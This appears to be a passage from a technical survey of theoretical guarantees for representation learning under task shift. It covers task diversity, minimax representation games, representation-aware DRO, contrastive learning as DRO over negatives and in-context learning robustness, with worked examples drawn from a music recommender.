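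Collins and colleagues treat a task as a source of small learning problems, and the model adapts afresh to each problem. A mixture of tasks here means that each problem is drawn from one of the tasks at random. In an even mixture of the Greek and Hebrew alphabets, each problem is equally likely to contain Greek letters or Hebrew ones, but none contains both, so a problem that requires telling Greek letters from Hebrew ones lies outside the hull.

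The same is true of most of their sine waves. The training waves have amplitudes between 0.1 and 1.05 or between 4.95 and 5. A mixture of waves with amplitudes 1 and 5 contains only those two amplitudes, so it never produces a wave of amplitude 3. Of the 490 narrow amplitude ranges they test, 390 are outside the hull, as are all 20 of the new alphabets in their handwriting test. The guarantee therefore can't explain any improvement on those tasks.

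The guarantee also depends on the model adapting after the problem is drawn. Suppose two users share an account, and one likes fast songs as strongly as the other dislikes them. If the company fits a new head for each listening session, the loss can be zero for both users, and the account is a mixture in the required sense. If it fits a single head to the pooled ratings, the two tastes cancel, the best prediction is the average rating, and the loss is 1, even though the same representation serves each user perfectly. The convex-hull theorem is therefore a guarantee about new proportions of known tasks, with sampling error included.

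### Diverse training tasks

Someone whose taste lies between two known tastes is not a mixture of them in this sense, yet a good representation should serve that person well. Tripuraneni and colleagues explain when it does. They assume that there is a true representation h*, that the output of every task depends on the input only through h*, and that each task has its own head. They then compare any candidate h′ with h* in two ways. The *task-averaged representation difference* is the extra loss that comes from using h′ with the best available heads, averaged over the training tasks. The *worst-case representation difference* is the largest extra loss on any new task in a stated class, again with the best head. The training tasks are *diverse* if, for every candidate,

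worst-case difference ≤ average difference / ν + ε

for some positive ν and a small ε. Average training makes the average difference small, and ν converts this into a bound for every new task in the class, even one that an adversary picks after training. With T training tasks, m examples of each and m₀ examples of the new task, the extra loss is at most of order

(1/ν) × √((C_h + T × C_f)/(mT)) + √(C_f/m₀)

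leaving out constants and logarithms. C_h and C_f measure the complexity of the representation and of a head. In earlier bounds for Baxter's environment, the error due to the representation fell only with the number of tasks. Here it also falls with more examples per task, which suits developers who have a lot of data on a few tasks.

The following example shows what diversity requires. Suppose each song has scores for tempo, vocals and loudness, which are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. The representation can hold two numbers per song, and no user cares about loudness. If every training user rates songs by tempo alone, (tempo, loudness) fits the training data as well as (tempo, vocals), so neither average training nor DRO can distinguish them.

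Now suppose vocals account for 1% of the variance in each training user's ratings, with half of the users liking prominent vocals and half disliking them. The training tasks now span both directions, but the vocals direction only weakly. Consider a representation that encodes tempo correctly but stores only an equal blend of vocals and loudness. A head can recover only half of the variance in vocals from the blend, so the extra loss is 0.005 for every training user and 0.5 for the new vocals listener. Here ν is 0.01, and an error that is hard to notice in training is a hundred times larger for the new listener. DRO does not help, since every training user has the same loss. If half of the training users rated by tempo alone and half by vocals alone, ν would be 0.5, and the same representation would have an average extra loss of 0.25, which the developer would notice.

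In this linear setting, ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of aaᵀ over the training tasks, where a is the vector of weights that a task puts on the true features. If all these vectors have length 1, ν is at most 1 divided by the number of features. For a representation with 4,096 features, like the largest DINOv3, the guarantee on a new task is therefore at least 4,096 times weaker than the average training result, even when the training tasks are perfectly spread out.

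DRO can give a stronger guarantee than average training when one group of training users is much smaller than another and the representation has room for the features both need. Suppose there are 50 tempo listeners and 5 vocals listeners. For average training, ν is 1/11, so even if the average extra loss is 0.01, the extra loss on a new task could be as high as 0.11. If DRO reduces every training user's extra loss to 0.01, the extra loss for any listener who combines the two tastes is at most 0.02, regardless of the relative sizes of the two groups.

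Even this advantage fades with enough data if h* is among the candidates. Average training then drives the extra loss towards zero on every training task, however rare, so it ends up with the same information as DRO. In the earlier example with one number per song, no candidate could serve as h*, so the choice of objective still mattered.

Diversity also covers some tasks that the convex-hull theorem does not. For example, a sine wave of amplitude 3 is the average of waves of amplitude 1 and 5 with the same phase. If linear heads on the same features fit both waves, the average of the two heads fits the amplitude-3 wave. But this argument assumes a new head on fixed features, whereas Collins and colleagues adapt the whole network with a gradient step.

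### Span and coverage in decision problems

In *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process*, Lu, Yue and colleagues (2025) apply similar conditions to contextual bandits, where an agent sees a situation, chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. They first train a shared representation on several tasks, then freeze it and learn a linear head for a new task.

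Their *span* condition requires the new head to be a weighted sum of the training heads, where the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than a constant. The limit matters because large weights can amplify errors in the training predictions. In the example where vocals account for 1% of the variance, a pure vocals taste equals 5 times the head of a user who likes vocals minus 5 times the head of one who dislikes them. This new task is in the span, but the absolute weights add up to 10, so errors can grow tenfold and squared errors a hundredfold.

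The second condition, *coverage*, concerns the inputs. Lu and colleagues require the training data to determine the predictions at every input in the new task, instead of assuming that all tasks share one input distribution. A constant κ measures how well the data do so. For example, a new user may care only about tempo, which the representation captures well, but listen to a genre that is absent from the training data. The network may then misjudge the tempo of those songs, and a linear head cannot in general correct the error.

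Under both conditions, the average reward lost per round on the new task has two parts. The first falls as the agent learns its new head. The second comes from errors in the frozen representation, so more practice on the new task does not reduce it. It shrinks only with pretraining, in proportion to 1/√(κ × pretraining steps), so if κ is four times smaller, the developer needs four times as much pretraining to compensate. Lu and colleagues prove this for bandits. They leave problems in which actions affect later situations to future work, although they expect no essential difficulty.

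*A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning* (Chan, Pereida and Bergstra, 2023) gives a bound for such sequential problems, in which an agent copies an expert's demonstrations. The bound replaces the average loss with an analogous error and again divides by a measure of task diversity. It is loose because early mistakes can affect everything that follows. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the largest possible error is 100, but the bound multiplies the square root of the prediction error by about 28,000, so it is informative only when the prediction error is below about 1 in 80,000.

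Later bounds often separate the kinds of shift. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has separate terms for changes in starting situations, the effects of actions, and rewards. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) studies models that infer a task from examples in their prompt. Its bound under shift allows the inputs to change but keeps the distribution of tasks the same. With either bound, we still need to say in advance how the future will differ.

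### What a developer can check in advance

| Guarantee | What must be true of the new task | What the developer can check before it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T theorem | It comes from the same environment as the training tasks | The worst training loss, but not whether the environment will stay the same |
| Extension to shift and tail-risk bound | No task becomes more than 1/α times as likely | The tail loss on held-out tasks, but not the cap on the shift |
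| Convex-hull bound | It is a mixture of training tasks, and the model adapts to each problem separately | The worst training loss and, in a closed system, whether new tasks can appear at all |
| Task diversity | It uses the same true features, in directions that the training tasks span | How widely the fitted heads spread, within the learned features |
| Span and coverage | Its head is a moderate combination of old heads, and its inputs resemble earlier ones | The overlap of the inputs, if unlabelled examples from the later use are available |

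The worst training loss is the easiest quantity to measure, but it is informative only with an assumption about where new tasks come from. A company can test that assumption on its own history by training on users who joined before a certain date and measuring the loss on those who joined afterwards. This would reveal a shift that has already happened, and could also suggest a value for α, but only if the company can sort its users into recognisable kinds and measure how much each kind has grown.

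Diversity is harder to check. Chan and colleagues write that there is still no practical way to measure it before training. After training, a developer can test whether the fitted heads use all the features. In the example where every training user is a tempo listener, the heads would put no weight on the second feature, a useful warning that the tasks lack diversity. But if the representation held only one number per song, the heads would use it fully and the tasks would look diverse, even though the representation leaves out vocals. The test is therefore more trustworthy when the representation has more features than the training tasks seem to need.

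## Theory: the best representation when an adversary chooses the task

The guarantees above bound the loss on new tasks for whatever representation training produces. A developer may also want to know which representation to aim for, given only a rough idea of the later tasks. *A representation-learning game for classes of prediction tasks* (Uzan and Weinberger, 2024) formulates this question as a game and solves it exactly for linear models.

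### The game and the class of tasks

The first player chooses a representation that reduces each input x to r numbers. The second player then chooses a task from a class F that both players know. The payoff is the regret, which here means the lowest loss a head can reach from the r numbers minus the lowest loss a predictor can reach from all of x. The first player tries to minimise the regret and the second tries to maximise it. In the music example, the company first decides what to store about each song, and then a listener arrives who cares about exactly the information the company didn't store.

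The class F describes what the developer knows in advance. If F contains a single task, the game is ordinary supervised learning. If it contains a finite list of tasks, the game is multi-task learning, and the best fixed representation is the one group DRO would choose if it used regret instead of loss. Often the developer has no list but knows something general, for example that the outer pixels of a photograph rarely matter for recognising its subject. This knowledge leaves infinitely many tasks in F but limits how much they can depend on each feature. If F contains every possible task, the developer has to learn the representation without supervision.

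Uzan and Weinberger assume that the developer knows the distribution of inputs and that the later task has plenty of labelled examples, so the regret measures only what the compression loses. More varied tasks improve the guarantee of Tripuraneni and colleagues, but here adding such tasks to F can raise the worst regret and never lower it, because the same r numbers must serve more tasks.

### The best fixed representation

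Suppose each song has d features with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ. A listener's rating is fᵀx plus noise, where the vector f holds the weights that the listener gives to the features. Heads are linear and the loss is squared error. The class F contains every f with

fᵀS⁻¹f ≤ 1

where S is a matrix that expresses the developer's prior knowledge. If S is diagonal, a large entry means that listeners may care a lot about that feature. Without some limit of this kind, the second player could make the regret arbitrarily large by scaling up f.

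The best fixed representation first *whitens* the features, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. It then keeps the r directions with the largest eigenvalues of the adjusted covariance matrix

M = Σ^½ S Σ^½

Its worst regret is the (r+1)th eigenvalue of M, the largest among the directions it drops. When the features are uncorrelated and S is diagonal, each eigenvalue is simply a feature's variance times its entry in S. Here is an example with three features:

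| Feature | Variance | Entry in S | Eigenvalue of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Vocals | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Loudness | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

If the company can store only one number per song, it should store tempo. The worst case is then a listener who cares only about vocals, with a regret of 2.

No other single number can guarantee a smaller worst-case error. Whatever number the company stores, some combination of tempo and vocals is uncorrelated with it, and F contains a listener who rates songs by that combination alone. The stored number doesn't help predict those ratings, so the error is their full variance, which is at least 2. The general result follows by the same argument, because some combination of the top r + 1 directions is always uncorrelated with all r stored numbers.

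Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way of compressing features without labels, keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most. In the example it would store loudness, and a tempo listener would have a regret of 4. PCA also depends on the units of measurement. Expressing tempo in units a tenth as large multiplies its variance by 100, so PCA would store tempo instead. The game's solution stays the same, because a listener's weight per unit of tempo falls to a tenth and tempo's entry in S falls to a hundredth.

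Uzan and Weinberger show that PCA solves a version of the game in which the only task is to reconstruct all the features. They also show that if S is the identity matrix, the best fixed representation keeps the same directions as PCA. Any advantage over PCA therefore depends on how well the developer knows what later tasks will need. If the company wrongly gave loudness an entry of 2, the eigenvalue would be 20 and the company would store loudness, as PCA does. Uzan and Weinberger leave learning S from earlier tasks to future work.

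The fixed solution is also good on average. Suppose we rescale F from an ellipsoid to a sphere and spread tastes evenly over its boundary. The average regret is then the sum of the dropped eigenvalues divided by d. Storing tempo gives (2 + 1)/3 = 1, the lowest possible value, so average training on these tastes would lead to the same choice. If the training tastes were spread unevenly, average training could store loudness instead.

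### Randomising between representations

In the earlier example with only tempo listeners and vocals listeners, storing an equal blend of the two features halved the worst loss. A blend does not help here because F also contains listeners who like fast songs and dislike prominent vocals in proportions that make the two preferences cancel out.

The company can do better by choosing at random what to store. Suppose it stores tempo with probability 2/3 and vocals with probability 1/3, and the second player knows these probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. The average regrets are

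- tempo listener: 1/3 × 4 = 4/3
- vocals listener: 2/3 × 2 = 4/3
- loudness listener: 1, since the company never stores loudness.

The regret for a listener with mixed tastes is a weighted average of these three regrets, so the worst average regret is 4/3, compared with 2 for the best fixed choice.

The company can do no better than 4/3, because the second player can also randomise. Suppose the second player picks a tempo listener with probability 1/3 and a vocals listener with probability 2/3. Storing tempo then gives an average regret of 2/3 × 2 = 4/3, and storing vocals gives 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. A blend of the two does no better, and storing loudness doubles the regret.

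Uzan and Weinberger prove that, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the lowest worst-case average regret is

(ℓ − r) / (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of directions that the company ever stores. It is always larger than r, and its value is the one that makes the expression largest. In the example, ℓ = 2 gives 1/(1/4 + 1/2) = 4/3 and ℓ = 3 gives only 1.14, which is why loudness never gets a turn. The company leaves out each of the ℓ directions with a probability proportional to 1/λᵢ. It needs at most ℓ + 1 different representations, even when there are thousands of ways to choose r directions out of ℓ.

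Randomising always gives a strictly lower worst-case regret than a fixed representation, but the gain can be tiny. With eigenvalues of 100, 2 and 1, the worst-case regret falls only from 2 to 1.96. The gain is large when many directions matter about equally. If all d eigenvalues are equal, the worst-case regret falls by the fraction r/d, so it halves when the representation keeps half of the directions. But randomising can make the average listener worse off. With eigenvalues of 4, 2 and 1, the average regret over evenly spread tastes rises from 1 to 1.22.

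### When a developer can randomise

The 4/3 is an average over draws. If the company draws once, gets vocals and keeps that representation, a tempo listener has a regret of 4, twice the worst case of always storing tempo. Uzan and Weinberger point out that the result for randomised representations applies to repeated games, such as routine data collection, whereas the guarantee for a fixed representation holds for a single representation. In their example, images are compressed by alternating at random between a method that smooths them and one that preserves their edges, which ensures that tasks that depend on edges remain possible.

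A developer who trains one model and keeps it for years draws a representation only once. Anyone who chooses a task after inspecting the released model also faces a fixed representation, so it is hard to keep the draw hidden from the second player. A developer who worries about an unlucky draw would want to minimise something other than the expected regret. *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction* (2020) gives an algorithm for finding the best randomised strategy under a worst-case risk measure other than the expected value, but for the problem of disrupting a network.

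Training both representations and picking one at random for each song makes sense only when storage or transmission per input is the bottleneck. If the company has room to store both numbers for every song, then r = 2 and the fixed regret is 1, which is lower than 4/3. Randomising also requires more labels, because the theorem assumes that the predictor can depend on which representation was picked, so each representation needs its own head. A new listener with 20 ratings would have about 13 for fitting the tempo head and 7 for the vocals head. For a shared model such as DINOv3, or for Spotify's user representation, the fixed solution seems more relevant.

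### An algorithm for other losses and for networks

The formulas apply only to linear models with squared error. For other cases, Uzan and Weinberger propose an algorithm that builds a mixture of representations by adding one at a time.

1. Start with a single representation.
2. Find the task in F with the highest average regret under the current mixture, by gradient steps or, if F is a short list, by checking every task.
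3. Train one more representation to reduce the regret on the tasks found so far, and leave the earlier representations unchanged.
4. While doing so, fit a head for every pair of representation and task, and adjust the probabilities of both with the exponential update.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end keep the mixture with the lowest worst regret.

The procedure resembles *boosting*, which adds simple classifiers one by one and trains each mainly on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong.

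They have no proof that the algorithm converges, because the game is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. In the linear case, where the optimum is known, the algorithm's regret was 15% to 20% above it with r = 5, and the results got worse as r increased. An error of that size can cancel the benefit of randomising. With eigenvalues of 100, 2 and 1, a mixture 15% above the optimum would have a regret of about 2.25, and the company would do better with the fixed formula. They also tried the algorithm on networks with one hidden layer. The regret fell as they added representations, but nobody knows the optimum there.

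Uzan and Weinberger compared their mixture with PCA on synthetic images of 625 pixels, each containing four shapes from a set of six. Each of the six tasks is to tell whether a particular shape is present. The representation is linear and the heads are logistic regressions. They trained the best representation for each task, measured how well it served all six, and used the six-by-six table of results to calculate the best probabilities for the mixture. On 1,000 fresh images, PCA needed at least 12 dimensions to match the mixture with r = 3, and more than 15 to match the mixture with r = 1.

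Much of this gap probably comes from the labels. Uzan and Weinberger trained the mixture on the six tasks they tested it on, whereas PCA used no labels and a single fixed representation. The mixture also beat PCA on the average task by a wide margin, which suggests that knowing the tasks mattered more than guarding against the worst one. A more informative baseline would be a fixed representation with fewer than six dimensions, trained on the average loss over the six tasks. With six dimensions, it could hold one score per shape, which is all that linear heads would need.

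### When the task comes first

An earlier paper, *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020), describes a game with the opposite order of moves. Alice chooses a task and a family of classifiers, Bob trains a representation for her, and Alice then fits a classifier to a finite sample. Several classifiers may fit the sample equally well, and Bob wants even the worst of them to do well on new data. The worst case is therefore over classifiers, with the task fixed.

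Bob's ideal representation lets some classifier in the family predict the labels as well as possible, but lets none of them tell apart two inputs with the same label, so a classifier has nothing to overfit. Dubois and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label, every classifier that minimises the training loss on such a representation reaches the best achievable expected loss. To approximate the ideal, they add heads that try to predict arbitrary labels within each class, and they train the representation to make these heads fail. In their image experiments, this reduced the log loss of the worst classifier they could find from 10.23 without regularisation to 1.41, and the average loss from 4.62 to 1.38.

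Such a representation discards whatever the chosen task does not need. When Dubois and colleagues overlaid handwritten digits on photographs, stronger training of this kind made the digits harder to read from the representation. This helps if the digits are only a distraction, but it would ruin a later task that required reading them. The method therefore suits a developer who already knows the task.

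### Features for an average task

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Universal Feature Selection in High-Dimensional Inference*, Huang, Makur and colleagues (2017) choose the feature before the task is known, but they considered and rejected the worst case as a criterion because it cannot rank features. In their example, an analyst has data on which films customers choose and must settle on a numerical feature of films before knowing which customer trait, such as age or income, to infer from it. Huang and colleagues score a feature by how much of the evidence about the trait it retains. For any feature there is some trait about which it retains no evidence, so every feature has a worst-case score of zero.

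They maximise the average score instead, over traits spread evenly in all directions. The calculation assumes that each trait changes the distribution of customers only slightly. The solution comes from the matrix with entries

P(x, y) / √(P(x) P(y))

where P(x, y) is the probability of customer x together with film y. The largest singular value belongs to a constant feature, which carries no information, so the best feature is the one that belongs to the second largest.

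The analyst can find it by averaging. They give each film a random score and shift the scores so that their mean is zero. They then give each customer the average score of the films that customer chooses, give each film the average score of its customers, and repeat these two averaging steps, rescaling the scores occasionally. In a preliminary test on handwritten digits, a single layer of such features had an error rate of 2.4%, which Huang and colleagues described as comparable to that of a standard two-layer convolutional network.

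Their objection to the worst case depends on how they score features. If they scored features by the amount of evidence lost, as with regret, the worst case would differ between features. The argument about tempo and vocals would then apply, and the feature that Huang and colleagues found by averaging would also have the lowest possible worst-case loss.

### An ambiguity set built around past tasks

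Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, an extension of a 2025 conference paper, take a representation from earlier tasks as given and use it to decide which shifts a new task should guard against. The new task is a linear prediction problem with few examples and a vector of weights β. The representation consists of directions θ₁, …, θₘ, which could be the fitted weights of m earlier tasks. An ordinary Wasserstein ball around the new task's data charges the squared distance for moving an input from x to u. Their method, READ, adds a surcharge:

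cost = ‖x − u‖² + Σ cⱼ (θⱼᵀ(x − u))²

A large cⱼ heavily penalises shifts along θⱼ, so the ambiguity set consists mostly of shifts in other directions. Setting every cⱼ to zero gives ordinary Wasserstein DRO.

For linear regression, minimising the worst case over this set is equivalent to minimising the root-mean-square error plus a penalty that grows as β moves away from the span of the earlier directions. With an infinite surcharge, the penalty applies only to the part of β outside that span. READ therefore amounts to a regression that pulls the new head towards the old ones. Cross-validation sets the surcharges and can reduce the influence of irrelevant earlier tasks.

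The theorem on future tasks concerns *confidence regions*, which are sets of weights constructed to contain the current task's true β with a stated probability, such as 95%. Wang, Si and Liu assume that current and future tasks share a fixed component in the span of the earlier directions. Each task adds random deviations to it, with variance τ² in directions inside the span and σ² in directions outside it. The deviations are about as small as the sampling error. With uncorrelated features of variance 1 and the same surcharge c on every direction, they prove two results for large samples:

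- If τ = 0, the probability that the region also contains a future task's weights rises strictly with c.
- If τ² is positive but below a certain constant, an infinite surcharge still gives a higher probability than none.

The advantage comes from the region's shape. The region covers the current weights with the same probability as before, but it is narrower inside the span and wider outside it, where most of the future change takes place. The advantage holds even with some error in estimating the span, provided the estimate is close enough and τ is small. There is also a proof for deviations that do not shrink with more data, but it requires the developer to enlarge the region to match.

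In simulations with 15 examples per feature, they measured how often nominal 95% regions contained the weights of future tasks:

| Features | Directions in the span | τ/σ | READ | Wasserstein DRO | Average training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 94.4% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.30 | 74.8% | 49.0% | 53.3% |
| 15 | 7 | 0.05 | 91.6% | 63.4% | 74.0% |
| 15 | 7 | 0.30 | 52.7% | 30.5% | 40.1% |

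All three methods covered the current weights about 95% of the time. READ's advantage over the other two is large, but the simulated tasks follow the theorem's assumptions, and the comparison does not hold the size of the regions constant. Wang, Si and Liu acknowledge that higher coverage can come with more uncertainty outside the span. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO did worse than average training in every row, so protecting all directions equally did not help against these shifts.

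The results for prediction do not depend on the size of a region. In simulations with many earlier directions, where future tasks varied as much inside the span as outside it, READ's average error was 16% below that of the strongest competing method. On real data, the task was to predict the level of a protein on human bone-marrow cells from the activity of 400 genes, with eight other proteins as the earlier tasks. Averaged over nine proteins, READ explained 51% of the variance, compared with 45% for the best competing method that used the other proteins and 36% for ordinary DRO, which did not use them.

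READ's protection depends on identifying the stable part correctly from the earlier tasks. If all the company's earlier listeners cared about tempo, READ would allow for future listeners who also care about vocals, but it would allow for little change in how strongly listeners respond to tempo.

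## Theory: robustness that ordinary pretraining already provides

DRO prepares for a worst case on purpose, but minimising an average loss can protect against some shifts too. The simplest reason is the chi-squared bound from the discussion of ambiguity sets, which *Scalable Information Inequalities for Uncertainty Quantification* (2016) lists as the Chapman-Robbins inequality. It holds for any model, whatever its training objective, and limits the rise in expected loss to √(chi-squared distance) times the standard deviation of the task losses. Suppose the task losses lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After a shift with a chi-squared distance of 1, the expected loss is at most 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. A shift has this size if half of the training mix disappears and the other half becomes twice as common. More drastic shifts of the same kind give these limits:

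| Share of the training mix that remains | Chi-squared distance | Limit on expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1/10 | 9 | 0.17 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.52 |
| 1/500 | 499 | 1.14 |

The last limit is useless because no loss exceeds 1, and total failure is possible in that case. With 1,000 equally common tasks, two could have a loss of 1 without contradicting the mean or the standard deviation, and the later mix could consist of only those two. For a task absent from training, the distance is infinite and the inequality gives no limit.

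Training on the average loss doesn't directly control the standard deviation, but a low mean restricts it. For losses between 0 and 1, the variance is at most mean × (1 − mean), so a mean of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of at most 0.14 and a limit of 0.16 at distance 1. For any fixed distance, the limit approaches zero as the mean does. A developer who can make the average loss small enough therefore has little to gain from using DRO to protect against moderate shifts.

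### Contrastive learning as DRO over negatives

*Contrastive learning* is a standard way to train a representation without labels. The music company could take a short clip from a song (the *anchor*), a second clip from the same song (the *positive*) and clips from random other songs (the *negatives*). Training brings the features of the anchor and the positive closer together and pushes those of the negatives away. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the most common loss, InfoNCE, which treats the problem as picking the positive out of the whole set:

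InfoNCE = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ))]

Here s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to the positive, and sⱼ is its similarity to negative j. Both usually lie between −1 and 1. The *temperature* τ is a later addition, according to *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026).

*Understanding Contrastive Learning via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that this contrastive loss performs DRO over the distribution of negatives. Their version of the loss leaves the positive out of the denominator and averages over the negatives instead of summing.

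1. Start with a simpler objective, the mean similarity to the negatives minus s⁺. Lower values are better.
2. Replace that mean with the highest mean similarity under any distribution of negatives within a KL radius η of the original one.
3. Apply the dual formula for KL balls. The highest mean similarity equals the minimum over λ > 0 of λη + λ log(mean of exp(sⱼ/λ)).
4. Write τ for the best λ and subtract s⁺. The result is τη + τ × [log(mean of exp(sⱼ/τ)) − s⁺/τ].

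The expression in square brackets is InfoNCE, and the worst-case distribution weights each negative in proportion to exp(sⱼ/τ). A lower temperature means a larger radius. For example, suppose an anchor has three negatives with similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.1. At τ = 0.5 their weights are 0.68, 0.21 and 0.11, which corresponds to a radius of 0.27. At τ = 0.1 the first negative has 99.7% of the weight, and the radius is 1.08.

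In the proof, the developer chooses the radius, which determines the temperature. In practice, developers fix the temperature, so the radius varies between anchors and changes during training. Wu and colleagues give the approximation τ ≈ √(variance of the similarities / 2η). In the example, the approximation gives a temperature of 0.51 for the smaller radius, close to the true value of 0.5, but 0.25 for the larger radius, where the true value is 0.1.

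The result helps to explain why contrastive learning works despite poor negatives. CIFAR10 contains small photographs in ten equally common classes, so about a tenth of random negatives are false negatives, which show the same kind of object as the anchor. Ideal sampling would leave these out. Removing a tenth of the distribution is a KL shift of log(1/0.9), or 0.105, so any radius above that covers the ideal distribution. When Wu and colleagues varied the share of false negatives, the best temperature fell as the share rose, as predicted by the theory. On STL10, another image set, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 81.1% to 87.9%, about the same accuracy as two methods designed to correct for false negatives.

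However, the worst-case weights are largest for the negatives most similar to the anchor, which are also the most likely to be false negatives. A lower temperature therefore puts more weight on examples that ideal sampling would remove, so the guarantee holds but may be loose. Wu and colleagues also warn that InfoNCE overweights the hardest negatives and outliers. Their alternative concentrates the weights around a chosen level of similarity, but it improved only slightly on a well-tuned temperature, raising the language model BERT's average score on sentence-similarity tests from 76.8 to 77.0.

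All of this protects against changes in the negatives but not in later tasks, which do not appear in the objective. Suppose the company makes its positive pairs by playing the same clip at two volumes. An encoder that stores loudness then makes the positives less similar, so training favours encoders that discard it. A later listener who cares about loudness will get bad predictions, and no reweighting of the negatives would prevent this. Even for negatives, the protection is approximate. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a finite batch has to stand in for both the sampling distribution and its worst case, so a kind of song missing from the batch cannot gain weight.

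A developer can tailor the loss to a particular shift, but this requires extra information. The method in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) uses a lower temperature for negatives that probably come from the same domain as the anchor. This trains the encoder more strongly to separate those negatives from the anchor by features other than the domain.

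### Why the worst case over negatives needs a limit

Even if a moderate radius helps, taking the worst case over every possible choice of negatives can make the encoder useless. Jiang, Ishwar and Aeron (2022), in *Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning*, proved that this objective has a solution in which the encoder gives every input the same features.

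Their adversary may match negatives to anchors in any way, as long as each input is a negative as often overall as under random sampling. It can therefore use each anchor as its own negative. The similarity to the negative is then 1, the highest possible value, so the similarity to the positive cannot exceed it. For a broad class of losses that includes InfoNCE, this means no encoder can do better in the worst case than a tie between the two similarities. A constant encoder achieves this tie because all its similarities are 1.

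An encoder that maps all clips of a song to one point, and different songs to different points, achieves the same tie, so the objective cannot distinguish an excellent representation from a worthless one. InfoNCE at a moderate temperature does distinguish them. In Wu and colleagues' version with τ = 0.5, the constant encoder has a loss of 0, while an encoder with similarities of 1 for positives and 0 for negatives has a loss of −2.

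Jiang and colleagues correct their objective by preventing an input from being its own negative and adding a KL penalty for departing from random sampling. The resulting weights again grow exponentially with similarity, so the corrected method closely resembles InfoNCE.

### In-context learning

A model doing *in-context learning* solves a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The company could give a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, a new user's ratings of 20 songs and have it predict the rating of another song. To pretrain it, the company would repeatedly draw a user, put some of that user's ratings in the prompt, and minimise the squared error on a further song. The network must then infer the user's taste as it makes the prediction, so the company doesn't fit a separate head.

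The pretraining objective is an average over tasks, and the predictor that minimises it is Bayesian. It weights each possible task by how common the task was in pretraining and how well it fits the prompt, then averages the tasks' predictions. With enough examples, the evidence in the prompt outweighs the task proportions from pretraining, so changing those proportions may do little harm.

Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, made this argument precise for *nonparametric regression*, where the task is to estimate an unknown function from noisy examples, assuming only that it has a certain smoothness. Pretraining mixes several levels of smoothness, and smoother functions are easier to learn. At test time all tasks come from one level, with a further shift within it. The proof starts from a bound on the regret:

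expected regret ≤ 4R × √((χ² + 1) × E) + 2B

χ² is the chi-squared distance of the test tasks from the pretraining mix, and R limits the size of the functions' values. E is the gap between the transformer's average loss in pretraining and the lowest possible one. B is the mean squared error of the ideal Bayesian predictor on the test tasks. The shift multiplies only E, which shrinks with a larger transformer and more data. B needs no such correction because Ma and colleagues bound the Bayesian predictor's error on every task in the pretraining range, so no reweighting of those tasks can break the bound.

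With n examples in the prompt, smoothness β and d inputs, they prove that the expected regret is at most

C × n^(−2β/(2β + d))

for every test distribution within a given chi-squared distance of the tasks at that level. The transformer does not need to know β. With five inputs, ten times as many examples divide the bound by 2.8 for β = 2 and by 4.1 for β = 4. They prove a second version for *multi-index models*, functions that depend on the inputs only through r combinations of them. There r replaces d, so with r = 1 and β = 2 the same increase in examples divides the bound by 6.3.

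If the shift increases the probability of each task by a bounded factor, a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on these rates, even if it knows the test distribution. DRO could therefore reduce the constant C or help a transformer that is too small, but it could not make the regret fall faster as the prompt grows.

The theorem is less helpful for a model of a given size. It assumes that training finds the lowest average loss, and it doesn't specify how large the transformer must be, only that its size and the amount of data should grow with the shift. The first bound indicates the accuracy required. With four equally common levels and R = 1, keeping the first term below 0.01 at a chi-squared distance of 1 from one level requires E to be below about 0.0000008. At a distance of 99, E must be 50 times smaller. Ma and colleagues accept that fine-tuning may still help when the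 model is too small, the data too limited or the shift too large.

They also tested a 24-layer transformer on functions of five inputs, with 30 examples per prompt. To create a shift, they drew some of the random coefficients that define each function from between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1. The error changed little. The chi-squared distance of such a shift grows from 1 for a single coefficient to 1,023 for ten independent ones.

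### Does a larger model tolerate larger shifts?

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, propose an explicit relation between model size and robustness. Their tasks are linear regressions with d inputs, and each task is a vector of weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The model is a transformer with one simplified attention layer and ordinary pretraining. They use DRO only to evaluate it, by taking the worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the expected test distribution. Their bound is

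worst expected loss ≤ expected loss without the shift + C₁ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/(2√N) + a term of order 1/N

where N is the number of examples in the prompt and m is the size of an attention head, their measure of capacity. From this they conclude that, for a fixed tolerable increase in loss, the largest safe radius is at least a constant times √m. Four times the capacity would thus double the tolerable shift.

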